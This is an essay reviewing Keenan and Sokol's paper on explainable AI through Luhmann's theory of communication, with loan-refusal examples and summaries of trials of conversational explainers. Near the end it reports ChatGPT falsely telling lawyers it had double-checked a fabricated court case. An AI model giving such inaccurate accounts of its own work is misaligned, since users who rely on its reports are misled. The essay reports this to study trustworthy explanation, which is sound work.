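# Keenan and Sokol on explainable AI and Luhmann's theory of communication

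## The paper and the problem it addresses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. In *Mind the Gap!*, Bernard Keenan and Kacper Sokol (2023) argue that explaining an output is an act of communication as the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann defined it. They conclude that a tool can select information and present it well but cannot ensure that anyone understands it, and that designers should build tools that people can keep questioning. Keenan is a legal scholar who works with Luhmann's theory of social systems, and Sokol is a computer scientist who builds explanation tools and tests how people read them.

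### The vocabulary of explainable AI

A statistical model that a bank uses to sort loan applications is an automated decision-making (ADM) system, meaning a data-driven model whose outputs people use to make or support decisions. The term applies whether the bank acts on the model's score directly or a loan officer considers the score before deciding. An explainer is a tool that produces an explanation of the output, such as a program showing that an applicant's debts counted most heavily against her. The explainee is the person who receives the explanation. This could be the applicant, the loan officer or a judge, and they will not all want to know the same thing.

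A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after an opaque model has given its output. A common technique is to feed the model many slightly altered copies of the application, record how the score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. The alternative is to build an interpretable model, whose workings people can follow directly (researchers also call this ante-hoc interpretability). An example is a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for debt.

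A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. Suppose a bank approves an application when income minus one and a half times existing debt is at least £15,000. An applicant with £30,000 of income and £12,000 of debt reaches only £12,000, so the bank turns her down. She would have got the loan with an income of £33,000 or with debts of £10,000. A tool that gives only one of these explanations needs a rule for choosing, and the usual rule is to look for the smallest change. Given an application *x* and a model *f*, the tool searches for the *x′* that minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*), some measure of the distance between applications, while *f*(*x′*) = approve. If *d* counts every pound equally, the applicant hears about her debts, because £2,000 is less than £3,000. If the designer decides that a change in debt should count double, she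 hears about her income. She has no say in this choice and probably does not know that anyone made it.

### What XAI took from the social sciences

For some years, the people who built explainers relied mainly on their own sense of what made a good explanation. Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg complained in 2017 that AI researchers were in effect writing explanations for themselves. In his long 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller tried to correct this by gathering work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. The review became one of the main routes by which social science entered the field.

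Two of its findings matter for Keenan and Sokol. One is that people prefer contrastive explanations. Someone who asks why the bank refused her a loan seldom wants the whole causal history. She wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, or why it approved her colleague but not her. A counterfactual answers such a question by naming a change that would have led to a different result. The other is that explanation is social. People expect it to work like a conversation, in which the person explaining considers what the listener seems to know already, and the listener can ask further questions.

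XAI researchers took up the first finding enthusiastically but, according to Keenan and Sokol, mostly neglected the second. Most tools deliver a single explanation, optimised for objectives that the designers chose in advance. One likely reason for the neglect is that a contrast is easy to turn into a computing problem. Finding the nearest *x′* is a minimisation, which computer scientists know how to do, but nobody has a comparable formula for a good conversation. Keenan and Sokol object to the single explanation because explainees differ too much in what they know and what they are trying to do. An explanation that is optimal by the designer's measure may not help a given person understand.

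Keenan and Sokol see the same habit even in research on human-computer interaction, where one might expect more attention to the listener. Researchers there often keep the type of explanation fixed, such as a counterfactual sentence in plain text, and vary the layout or interface to find out which version people will accept. Keenan and Sokol see some value in this work, but object that it treats the explainee only as a recipient when she is also a partner in the communication.

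As evidence that this problem causes harm, Keenan and Sokol cite a 2022 experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Niklas Kuehl and Yvette Machowski, in which participants who had received explanations of automated decisions still felt they lacked the information to judge whether the treatment was fair. They also cite reports of people ignoring or rejecting the output of advanced explainers in real use, and suggest that inadequate communication may be the overlooked cause. They are right to be tentative, because these results are consistent with their diagnosis but also with others. People who report too little information might be content with a longer explanation and not want a conversation, and people who ignore an explainer may simply distrust the underlying model.

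The word "mostly" matters because Keenan and Sokol themselves cite a fair amount of work on explanation as dialogue, from the formal models that the philosopher Douglas Walton began publishing in 2007 to Glass-Box, a voice-driven prototype that Sokol built with Peter Flach in 2018. They are criticizing the balance of the field and the tools that reach users, not claiming to have had the idea first.

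Algorithmic recourse, the branch of XAI that tells people what they could do to obtain a different decision, looks at first like an exception. Its researchers noticed early that a counterfactual on its own can be useless as advice, since nobody can become five years younger to qualify for a loan. In 2020, Sokol helped develop one of the methods that address this problem. It looks for a route from the refused application to an approved one through combinations of income, debt and other features that real applicants have, on the assumption that a person could follow such a route. Other researchers have since modelled what happens when someone acts on the advice, because taking a second job to raise one's income, for example, may also change other inputs to the model.

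The applicant can now act on the explanation and apply again. Keenan and Sokol still regard the exchange as one-sided, because neither the model nor the explainer can "change its mind", so only she can adjust. She can pay off £2,000 of debt, but she cannot reply that the bank has the wrong figure, or that the rule is a bad one because it treats her debt, most of which is a student loan, like a gambling debt. The explainer cannot take such a reply into account unless a programmer foresaw it, and only someone with access to the code and the skill to alter it could do more. A human loan officer could change her mind in response to the same objections, though she might not.

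A bank could answer that it has a complaints department for this. That seems right, and it means the point applies only to the tool on its own. It also leads towards Keenan and Sokol's view that one cannot judge an explainer apart from the organisation around it.

### The sociotechnical gap

The gap in the paper's title comes from Mark Ackerman, a researcher on software for group work, who in 2000 used the term "sociotechnical gap" for the distance between what people need from a system socially and what engineers can make it do. One of his examples was privacy. People decide case by case, often without thinking, who may know what about them, and their decisions change with the company they are in. A privacy protocol for the web had users enter these preferences in advance as settings. A list detailed enough to capture what people do in ordinary life would have been far too long for anyone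 to fill in. Ackerman did not expect the gap to go away soon, and thought his field should make studying it central.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues brought the idea to XAI in 2023. They used two case studies from different fields to build a framework for finding where a particular explanation tool falls short of what its users need, then applied the framework to a third case. They treat this gap as something a design team can survey and perhaps reduce.

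Keenan and Sokol adopt the term but describe the gap as a boundary between technical and social systems. The model and its explainer compute without understanding anything. For Luhmann, each social system, such as law, medicine or science, works only with its own communications, and its own procedures determine what counts as an explanation. Better engineering does not remove this boundary, but it can make the connection across it steadier, so that a court or a hospital can regularly use the model's output. Law and medicine also adapt to the new tools while researchers adapt the tools to these fields.

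Before automation, organisations relied on people to account for decisions, often people specifically qualified to weigh evidence. A loan officer who turned down an applicant, for example, could also justify the refusal to a branch manager or a regulator. When a model takes over the decision, the organisation also loses the person who could justify it, and making the model intelligible to one user does not make up for that loss. Keenan and Sokol therefore set explainable AI (XAI) the task of finding a "functional equivalence" to the arrangements that used to make decisions acceptable. Any one model will need several such arrangements, because insurers, investigators and the public demand different accounts.

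In law, people expect to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their legal rights. Keenan and Sokol think machines may be unable to meet this expectation, so that a system could reach the correct answer and still fail to produce a legally valid decision. The parties to a lawsuit also want different things, and each has a motive to pick the explanation that suits its side, whereas scientists who ask for an explanation usually want the same thing as the people giving it.

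Redrawing the gap in this way has a drawback. A design team that follows Ehsan and colleagues can ask whether the gap is smaller this year than last, but that question no longer applies if the gap is a boundary between kinds of system, because such a boundary has no size. Designers instead get a set of good questions to ask before they build anything: how the decision came to need making, how people handle it now and over what period, who reviews it, and on what grounds they accept or reject it. A team could answer all of these and still not know whether its explainer was better than the last one.

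### The authors, the workshop and the three versions

The collaboration began at the University of California, Berkeley, where the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing hosted a research programme called AI and Humanity in the summer of 2022. Storey (2022), in *AI and Humanity Research Cluster at UC Berkeley*, announced it as six weeks of joint work for some 20 to 25 researchers from law, the humanities, the social sciences and computer science. The organisers wanted participants to examine the idea of "the human" behind phrases such as "human-centred AI". Sokol gave a talk there, and according to Phan, O'Neill and Sokol (2022), in *Who is the ‘human’ in human-centred AI?*, the discussion afterwards turned to the links between social and technical theories of explanation and "sparked an interdisciplinary collaboration" to bring the two together. They do not say who else was involved,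 but Keenan and Sokol both say in their acknowledgements that they did part of the work while visiting the institute.

Keenan and Sokol date the workshop to June 2022 in the second version of their paper. *Simons Institute, AI and Humanity Workshop at UC Berkeley* (2022), a notice from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists the public workshop for 13 to 15 July. The June date most likely refers to the longer programme.

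Sokol's position seems to have changed during the work. In the talk, as Phan and colleagues report it, he argued that an explainer should be judged mainly by how well it helps people understand the model. In the final version of the paper, he and Keenan hold that one person's correct and confident understanding is not enough, because she has to act through a system such as medicine or law, which has its own rules for using what she has learned. They describe their proposal as a shift "from minds to systems".

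Keenan brought the systems theory to the paper. Birkbeck's *Bernard Keenan*, a staff profile from the London college where he taught from 2017, lists it among his research interests, along with surveillance and national security law. Before his doctorate he spent five years as a solicitor representing migrants and refugees, including in some national security cases, where the state often withholds its reasons. He is now a lecturer in law at University College London, according to TechTarget's *Bernard Keenan*. His recent book, *Interception* (2025), is a history of how the British and American governments have intercepted private communications.

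Sokol is a postdoctoral researcher in informatics at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Switzerland. The People-Centered Computing Lab's profile there, *Kacper Sokol*, gives his main subject as the explainability of predictive systems, especially in medicine. At the time of the workshop he was at RMIT University in Melbourne. *Kacper Sokol*, a profile from ADM+S, the Australian research centre that funded the paper, credits him with leading the development of FAT Forensics, a software toolkit, and with prototypes of explainers that work through dialogue. He had therefore tried to build conversational explainers before the paper criticised XAI for neglecting conversation.

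The paper exists in three versions. The first, from February 2023, already had the full title, which refers to bridging explainable AI and human understanding through Luhmann. The second followed in May 2023, with an introduction that describes the workshop. The third, from July 2024, is the fullest and adds a healthcare case study on why predictive models that do well in tests so rarely enter medical routine. The main argument takes up seven sections, and appendices cover social systems, communication media and organisations at greater length.

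Keenan and Sokol's paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or conference proceedings. Sokol's laboratory lists it under CoRR, the computer science preprint repository, with the date of the first version.

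## Why an explainer cannot guarantee understanding

### Luhmann's society without people

Luhmann held that society consists of communications and that people are not part of it. He described a person as a living body coupled to a psychic system, or individual consciousness. Communication needs both, but thoughts do not enter it directly. When a judge gives a ruling, later courts build on what she wrote, and any private doubts she had play no part in the law unless she puts them into words.

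Luhmann calls the general principle operational closure, meaning that nothing passes ready-made from one system into another. A closed system can still respond to events outside it. Courts react to bank failures by hearing cases, where a failure appears only as a claim, a debt or a breach. Keenan and Sokol therefore describe social systems as closed in how they operate but open in what they can notice.

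Closed systems can still affect one another regularly through what Luhmann called structural couplings. A contract, for example, couples the law and the economy. Lawyers ask whether it binds the parties and accountants ask what it will earn, so the same document gives each system a fixed point at which it can respond to the other. Language is the most general coupling because it links what people think to what they communicate. Keenan and Sokol want explanations to provide a similar link between a model's hidden computation and the people and institutions that have to use its output.

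### Communication without transmission

Unlike Luhmann, engineers usually think of communication as transmission. In the information theory of Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, a sender transmits a signal over a noisy channel, and a message of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. If a bank refuses half of its applicants, the word "refused" carries one bit. If it refuses nine in ten, the word carries only about 0.15 bits, because the applicant already had good reason to expect it. Shannon deliberately left out the meaning of the message, which allowed him to prove that suitable coding can make the chance of an error as small as the sender likes, as long as she transmits at a rate below the channel's capacity. If explaining a decision were transmission in this sense, engineers could make an explainer's failure rate as close to zero as they wanted.

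Luhmann treats communication as a combination of three selections rather than a transfer from sender to receiver. Information is what someone selects from everything she could have mentioned, utterance is the form in which she expresses it, and understanding occurs when an observer tells the two apart. Suppose a loan officer says gently that an applicant's debts are "a little on the high side". The applicant separates the content (the debts are too high) from the gentle manner, and may wonder what the manner means. Until she does so, no communication has taken place, just as none takes place when a letter goes unopened. What counts as information also depends on the applicant. Keenan and Sokol adopt Gregory Bateson's definition of information as a difference that makes a difference to whoever registers it, so a fact she already knew is not information to her.

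Two people in conversation cannot see into each other's minds, and both know it. Luhmann called this double contingency. Neither can be sure the other understood a remark as intended, so each guesses at what the other may have missed, watches the reply and tries again. On this account, language and institutions developed because they made understanding likely enough for people to rely on it.

Keenan and Sokol argue that an explainer takes no part in this effort because computers "do not know what they do not know" and cannot tell that a reader is lost. This describes a tool that only prints a chart well, but it fits current language models less well, since a chatbot can ask the applicant to put the explanation in her own words and then correct her. Keenan and Sokol would probably answer that the chatbot only simulates communication. Whoever is right, double contingency also prevents human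 explainers from guaranteeing understanding.

People can also observe how someone else observes, which Luhmann called second-order observation. Every observation picks something out and leaves the rest unmentioned, and a later observer can ask about what it left out. Keenan and Sokol treat the explainer itself as a second-order observer, because it registers how the model responds to applications. The applicant observes the explainer in the same way when she asks why it mentioned her income and not her debts. Any answer, such as that the designer's measure of distance favoured income, is also selective, so people can keep asking for as long as they have a reason to.

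### One refusal, three readers

Keenan and Sokol map Luhmann's three parts of communication onto explainable AI. Information is the insight about an output, usually numerical, that the explainer selects. Utterance is how the explainer conveys it: the type of explanation, the chart or sentence, the medium, and the procedure for getting the explanation. Understanding is the sense the explainee makes of the system, together with its relation to the social system in which she acts. The designer decides the information and the utterance but can only anticipate how the explainee will understand them.

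Information and utterance are harder to separate than this suggests. Keenan and Sokol count the type of explanation as utterance, but a counterfactual and a ranking of factors convey different facts about the model, so choosing between them also means choosing information. This matters little for the argument, since the designer chooses both the information and the utterance.

The applicant in the earlier example had an income of £30,000 and debts of £12,000, and her income minus one and a half times her debt fell £3,000 short of the bank's threshold. The explainer correctly reports that the bank would have approved her application if her income had been £33,000.

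The applicant reads this as advice. She finds a second job worth £3,000 a year and borrows £2,000 for a car to get to it. Her new result is 33,000 − 1.5 × 14,000 = £12,000, the same as before, because the explanation applied only if her debts stayed the same, which she wasn't told. She may also have concluded, for instance, that earning more makes people more reliable borrowers. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, point out that people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes, whereas most AI systems capture only correlations in their data.

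A credit officer at the bank already knows that income counts, so he learns only the size of the shortfall from the sentence. Suppose bank policy allows officers to review by hand any application that falls short by no more than a tenth of the applicant's income. The £3,000 shortfall is exactly a tenth, so he sees a near miss that he is allowed to reopen.

The applicant's lawyer knows that she earns her £30,000 working four days a week, which is equivalent to £37,500 full time. He concludes that the bank would have lent to her if she had worked full time. More women than men work part time, so he reads the sentence as possible evidence of indirect sex discrimination.

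All three have read every word correctly. A clearer sentence would not make their readings agree, because the officer's reading depends on a bank policy and the lawyer's on a legal test, and the explanation mentions neither.

### The argument and its wording

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. An explainee understands an explanation only when she tells apart what it conveys and how it conveys it.
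2. She does so with her own knowledge and purposes, and within the social system in which she is acting.
3. Minds and social systems are operationally closed, so an explainer cannot do it for her.
4. The designer of an explainer therefore controls only the information and the utterance.
5. Whatever information and utterance the designer chooses, some explainees may make something else of them than the designer intended.
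6. Therefore no explainer can guarantee that its explainees will understand.

Step 4 is true of the tool but not of the organisation that uses it. A bank can decide who receives counterfactuals and train its credit officers to read them. Training does not guarantee understanding either, but it acts on the reader directly, which a designer who works only on the tool cannot do.

Keenan and Sokol changed the wording of their conclusion as they revised the paper. In the first version they wrote that understanding "cannot be guaranteed by the explainer tool" but that designers can anticipate it, and they kept the sentence in section 7 of the second. In the third version they soften the point in the main text, in section 5, but keep the strict claim in an appendix, where they write that social systems make understanding more probable "but never with perfect certainty". They seem to me to have changed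 only the emphasis. The appendix rightly makes the claim about communication in general, whereas the earlier sentence could leave a reader thinking that explainers have a defect that people don't have.

### Whether the conclusion needs Luhmann

The conclusion follows from steps 4 and 5 alone, and neither requires a theory of society. Teachers know from experience that students differ and take different ideas from the same lesson. Luhmann's concept of closure offers a reason why step 5 holds, but someone who rejects closure can still accept step 5 from experience.

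*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) identifies similar limits more formally. It separates three things a person might come to understand: where the model switches from one output to another, where the correct answer changes in the world, and where the model is wrong. Without assumptions about what people already believe about the task, explanations can improve their understanding of the first but not of the other two. In the loan case, the applicant can learn from the counterfactual where the bank sets its cutoff, but to judge whether the bank was wrong about her, she needs her own idea of who repays loans. This distinction is more useful to a designer than knowing only that understanding isn't guaranteed, because it shows what an explanation can teach on its own.

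Luhmann adds that understanding belongs to systems as well as minds. Suppose the lawyer is herself the refused applicant. At home she reads the sentence as an amount she needs to earn, and at the office she reads it as evidence. Differences between people cannot explain this, since she is one person. Her differing purposes seem to explain part of it, but they do not settle whether a court will treat a counterfactual as evidence. The court decides that by its own rules, which she cannot change by understanding the model better. A test of individual users would miss a failure in court. Other sociologists of institutions could teach the same lesson without Luhmann's claim that people are outside society, so the lesson supports Keenan and Sokol's advice more firmly than it supports Luhmann's whole theory.

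Critics of Luhmann object that his concept of closed systems is too rigid to describe how technology and society shape each other. Keenan and Sokol reply in an appendix that social systems evolve by responding in their own terms to changes around them. They add that the theory can incorporate a wide range of existing research on technology in society.

The reply answers the charge of rigidity, but the theory then gives a designer little help in predicting whether courts will reject an explainer's output or begin to accept it. It can explain rejection by closure and acceptance by adaptation.

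### What readers take from explanations

The argument rules out any choice of information and utterance that would guarantee that every reader reaches the intended understanding, but it does not prevent a designer from raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 for most readers. Keenan and Sokol accept this, since they define the design task as finding selections that "make successful communication more probable than not". They also allow for measuring understanding, but note that a researcher can learn about someone's mental state only through what that person communicates.

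One way to test understanding is forward simulation, in which participants predict what the model will output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this method in an experiment and describes earlier evidence on understanding as mixed, with some types of explanation making people's predictions more accurate and others having no benefit or even being associated with worse results. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants who received interval counterfactuals understood the model significantly better than a control group without explanations. Interval counterfactuals give a range of values for which the model would confidently produce a certain output, instead of a single value such as £33,000. A designer's choice of information can therefore improve understanding, though not every choice does.

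Keenan and Sokol cite an experiment on loans as support. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) trained a model on 70% of 480 past home loan decisions, then showed online participants applications it had refused from the other 30%. They analysed 397 responses. Each participant saw one of four levels of information, each including everything in the level before it, and rated on a five-point scale whether they had adequate information about the decision and how trustworthy the system seemed.

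| What participants saw | Wanted more information | Adequacy of information (mean) | Trustworthiness (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the company refused the loan | 79% | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The factors and the applicant's values | 46% | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also the ranking of the factors | 37% | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three counterfactuals | 22% | 3.68 | 3.51 |

These results give Keenan and Sokol less support than the title suggests. The 79% had received no explanation, and a fixed text without dialogue brought the share down to 22%. The 22% is probably too low, because Schoeffer and colleagues counted people who left the question blank as satisfied. More importantly, they asked whether the information felt adequate, not whether anyone had understood it, and the participants were judging a stranger's refusal, not their own.

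The written comments are better evidence for the argument. Participants often took the inclusion of gender among the factors as a sign of bad intent, and many felt better on learning that the model ranked it last of eleven. One participant saw a contradiction in the length of the loan ranking so low when changing it would have secured approval, though both statements were true of the model. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly also found the information more adequate, as one would expect if the result of an explanation depends on the reader.

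*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test, in which 200 participants answered questions about four types of explanation: counterfactuals, descriptions of the model's structure, decision surfaces (pictures of which inputs lead to which output) and rankings of the importance of factors. Some questions concerned what an explanation stated, and others concerned what it left unspecified. Participants found the last two types especially easy to understand, but they were also especially prone to misread them because they tended to infer things that the explanations did not convey.

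A designer who picked a decision surface because people follow it easily could therefore mislead them about what it leaves out. The applicant who took out a car loan made the same mistake as these participants, since she understood the sentence about her income and guessed the rest. Xuan and colleagues also found that participants were overconfident when they misread an explanation. This is a reason to distrust any study that relies on people's own judgment of how well informed they were, including the one on loans.

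Some misreadings are predictable enough to prevent. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one that clears up the misconceptions the first is likely to cause. A line telling the applicant that the £33,000 figure assumed unchanged debts would have prevented her mistake, if the designer had thought to include it. It is harder to know how to help a reader who has already misunderstood. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants examined three explanations of individual predictions, one at a time, and tried to extract information from them, only some of which the explanations could support. The study examines whether access to further explanations can correct a misunderstanding that an earlier one produced, a question that evaluations of conversational explainers have mostly overlooked.

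## Dialogue with an explainer: the proposal and the trials

### What designers should build

Keenan and Sokol ask designers to choose information and utterance that make understanding likelier, and to let a reader who has misunderstood an explanation continue the exchange by asking for something else. The designer can fix the choice of information in advance, with a rule such as "report the smallest change", or leave it to the reader, who might tell the explainer to ignore her debts. Keenan and Sokol also allow a mixture of both.

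They expect different kinds of follow-up questions. "Why this and not that?" calls for a contrast, which a counterfactual can supply. "What goal was being sought?" is harder to answer. If the applicant asks why the bank multiplies her debts by one and a half, searching through altered applications won't reveal the reason. Whoever set the figure has to write the reason down, and if a learning algorithm set it, the answer may be that this figure fitted past repayments best.

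People may also want to ask about a decision long after it is made. Keenan and Sokol cite research on lung specialists, whose need for explanations changed over time, and they want people to be able to get answers for as long as legal or medical questions may arise. This requires more record-keeping than they describe. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant in January and retrains its model in March. If it has not kept the January model, the original application and the explainer's settings, a lawyer who asks in June will get an explanation of the retrained model instead of the one used to refuse his client.

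These are design principles. The paper contains no algorithm for choosing between explanations and no experiment showing that explainers built this way do better. Sokol's earlier research does include a working example.

### Glass-Box

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe how they built Glass-Box, their voice-driven prototype of 2018. It ran on a Google kit for making voice assistants and had a chat window for people who preferred to type. Users played one of ten fictional loan applicants and could change the applicant's details by saying, for example, "I am 27 years old, not 45." The underlying model, trained on a public set of German credit records, was a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests.

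A user could ask for a counterfactual in three ways. "Why?" returned the shortest one, "Why despite?" returned one that left out a feature the user named, and "Why given?" returned one that used it. Asking again returned more counterfactuals, each at least as long as the last, until none remained. The user could also ask "What if?", supplying the change herself, and hear what the model would decide.

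Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds a decision. The program represents each leaf as a row of ones and zeros that record the conditions on its path. The distance between leaves *a* and *b* is Σ|*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|, where features that appear on only one of the two paths count as zero. To find these answers, the program looks for the nearest leaves with the opposite decision. If the user adds a request such as "despite my debts", it removes every candidate that would change the debts.

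Such an explainer could have helped the applicant who took out a car loan. If she had asked "Why despite my debts?", it would have given her the income figure of £33,000. She could then have asked what would happen if she earned £33,000 and owed £14,000, and learned that the bank would still refuse her. But the program would not have suggested this question, so she would have had to suspect her mistake to ask it.

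Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from 6 AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival, but did not measure what anyone had understood. Many said the personalised answers gave them the information they wanted, which the default answer had not. Their most common worry was that they could not argue with the device or convince it that a decision was wrong. Users also tended to apply an explanation of one person's case to similar people, which the explanations did not support. The explanations also created a security problem, because each counterfactual reveals a threshold in the tree, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the model.

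Glass-Box let users change the content of an explanation, which Sokol and Flach consider the difference between an interactive explanation and an interactive display. A chart with sliders can respond to users and still explain the decision only in the designer's terms. Keenan and Sokol write that making the interface alone interactive offers "an illusion of agency". The distinction is useful, but Glass-Box gave users control only over the explanation, and they worried most about having no control over the decision.

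### Explaining as joint work

Keenan and Sokol draw on two accounts of what a fuller exchange would involve. In 2020, Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues proposed that explainer and explainee construct understanding together. In Keenan and Sokol's summary, the explainee gives cues about what she needs, and both partners monitor her progress and scaffold her knowledge, building each step on what she has already grasped. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, imagine an exchange without monitoring, in which an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times while she keeps misreading which term to isolate. A human tutor would notice the pattern and ask her what she thought had gone wrong.

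Richard Dazeley and colleagues (2021) sort explanations into levels. In the loan case, a zero-order explanation would state how the model reacted to its input: the debts were too high for the income. A first-order explanation would add the purpose, which is to limit defaults. A second-order explanation would also take account of what the applicant probably believes, for instance that only income counts. The highest level, which they call nth-order, concerns the expectations of a whole culture, such as the expectation that lenders will not penalise people for working part time. Keenan and Sokol propose using Luhmann's theory to structure this highest level.

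Both accounts call for an explainer that can detect whether its listener has understood. Dazeley and colleagues explicitly want it to detect signs that the listener has accepted the explanation. But Keenan and Sokol hold that computers cannot know what someone else has failed to understand. Glass-Box avoids this problem by leaving users to notice when they are lost and choose the next question. Not everyone will notice. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who misread an explanation were overconfident.

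### Trials of dialogue

Trials of dialogue measure three different outcomes. Comprehension is how well people can predict or judge the model. Trust is an attitude, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt. People can trust a model that does not deserve it. Decision quality is whether people decide better with the system's help.

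Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, used a human explainer to give dialogue the best chance of helping. They showed 120 people pictures marking the parts of an image that had led a neural network to its label, and asked them to pick the most accurate of three networks. All three gave the same labels to the five test images, so participants had only the explanations to guide their choice. Half the participants then chatted by text with a human expert they believed was an AI system, a method known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. The other half spent fifteen minutes reading about the explanations on their own. Everyone then repeated the test.

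Among participants who saw heat maps made by a method called Grad-CAM, the share of correct choices rose from 82% to 92% after a conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after reading. Among those who saw explanations from LIME, a method that relies on slightly altered copies of the input, the share rose from 38% to 53% after a conversation and from 37% to 40% after reading. Guessing would have given this second group 33%. Trust in the explanation method rose by almost 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation and by at most 0.2 after reading.

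These gains are substantial, but dialogue may not account for all of them. Many of the questions to the experts were basic, such as what a deep learning model is, and the readers had nobody to teach them. A good lecture might have worked as well. Zhang and colleagues had also chosen images for which the better networks had the more sensible explanations, which will not always be true in real cases.

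Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, came closer to isolating the effect of dialogue. Their participants studied a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations, and the other got the same explanations by clicking preset questions in a chat window. Both groups then predicted the model's output without help. The chat group did significantly better (p = 0.004), although its members rated their own understanding no higher. Those who improved most typically asked first which features mattered most and then explored individual features.

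Both groups had access to the same content, so the advantage probably came from having to decide what to ask or from not receiving everything at once. The result is somewhat uncertain because Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with an irrelevant feature, and the form of the explanation may have influenced who did so.

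He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, included a language model among the explainers they tested. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, and a second could also consult five types of explanation on a dashboard. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with set options, and for one of these groups the chat also drew attention to the factors they had based their first answer on. The last group could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which answered using the same five methods.

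| How participants got explanations | Correct final decisions | Took good advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer against bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with set options | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat steered to their own factors | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right, and the last two columns suggest why. People who had explanations more readily gave up wrong answers, but also right ones. He and colleagues call this over-reliance, and it was worst with the GPT-4 agent.

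Over-reliance is only part of the problem, because always following the model's advice would have given a score of 70%, higher than any group's average. Participants with the GPT-4 agent went against the advice in 11% of their final decisions. They were seven percentage points less accurate than the model, so they must have rejected correct advice in about 9% of decisions and incorrect advice in only about 2%.

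He and colleagues found no significant advantage in comprehension for chat over the dashboard, although they write in their abstract that chat improved understanding. The GPT-4 group was significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the model's most important features. People given explanations found the system more understandable and predictable, which He and colleagues count as a form of trust, but chat did not increase this significantly more than the dashboard did. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand more than they do. The GPT-4 results are exploratory because the researchers added that group after registering their hypotheses. GPT-4 is also old by now, and a newer model might choose explanations better, though greater fluency could also strengthen the illusion.

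Some newer experiments test explanations written by language models, without a conversation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's text to explanation charts raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26. Trust appeared to rise because people felt they understood more, which is worrying if that feeling can be wrong. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers judging trustworthiness were about 29% more accurate and 25% more confident with a language model's explanations. People who simply follow a model that is usually right would show the same gain in accuracy, so it matters what they do when the model is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources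 and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on incorrect ones.

The best evidence for Keenan and Sokol's proposal concerns comprehension, and it comes from a human expert and a menu of preset questions. None of the three dialogue trials tested the institutional side of the proposal. The participants were not accountable to a court or hospital, and none returned months later with a new question.

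### Whether an explainer can only simulate communication

Keenan and Sokol hold that an explainer can only simulate communication, because computers do not understand. Luhmann called minds and societies autopoietic, meaning they keep producing themselves out of their own operations, as one thought leads to the next. He regarded technology as allopoietic, meaning it changes only when something outside acts on it. Keenan and Sokol apply this even to learning algorithms, since people program, prompt and limit them. They conclude that designers must build in beforehand whatever options an explainer will have for continuing the exchange.

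This was true of Glass-Box, which answered any other question with "I cannot help you with this query." Conversational language models have largely removed that limit. If the applicant objects that most of her debt is a student loan, a chatbot can give her a relevant answer even though no programmer foresaw the objection. It can "change its mind" in the sense that it adapts the explanation to what she says. The bank's decision stays the same unless the bank has a way to act on her objection. An agent that can call other software, like the one in He and colleagues' trial, could in principle correct a wrong figure and run the application again. Whether it may do so depends more on the bank's rules than on whether computers understand.

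A chatbot that will answer anything may answer falsely, a risk that Glass-Box avoided by refusing some questions. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, recalls the American lawyers who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a court case it had cited was real. It falsely replied that it had double-checked and that the case existed. Berman concludes that language models can explain themselves in dialogue, but not in ways that people can trust. He proposes connecting the dialogue to an interpretable model so that the answers reflect how that model reasons. In a workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found explanations generated from such a model informative and could interpret them correctly. The risk should also be smaller when a language model explains a separate scoring model, because the bank can check its answers against that model.

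Luhmann's picture of technology may not fit language models. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, point out that a conventional program follows its instructions and could not have done otherwise, whereas meaning, for Luhmann, always involves selecting among possibilities. By learning from a vast record of human communication, a language model takes over choices that people have already made. Its answers could have turned out differently, and developers cannot trace them to rules that anyone wrote. Zönnchen and colleagues call this "artificial meaning production" and place it between the work of a tool and that of a thinking being.

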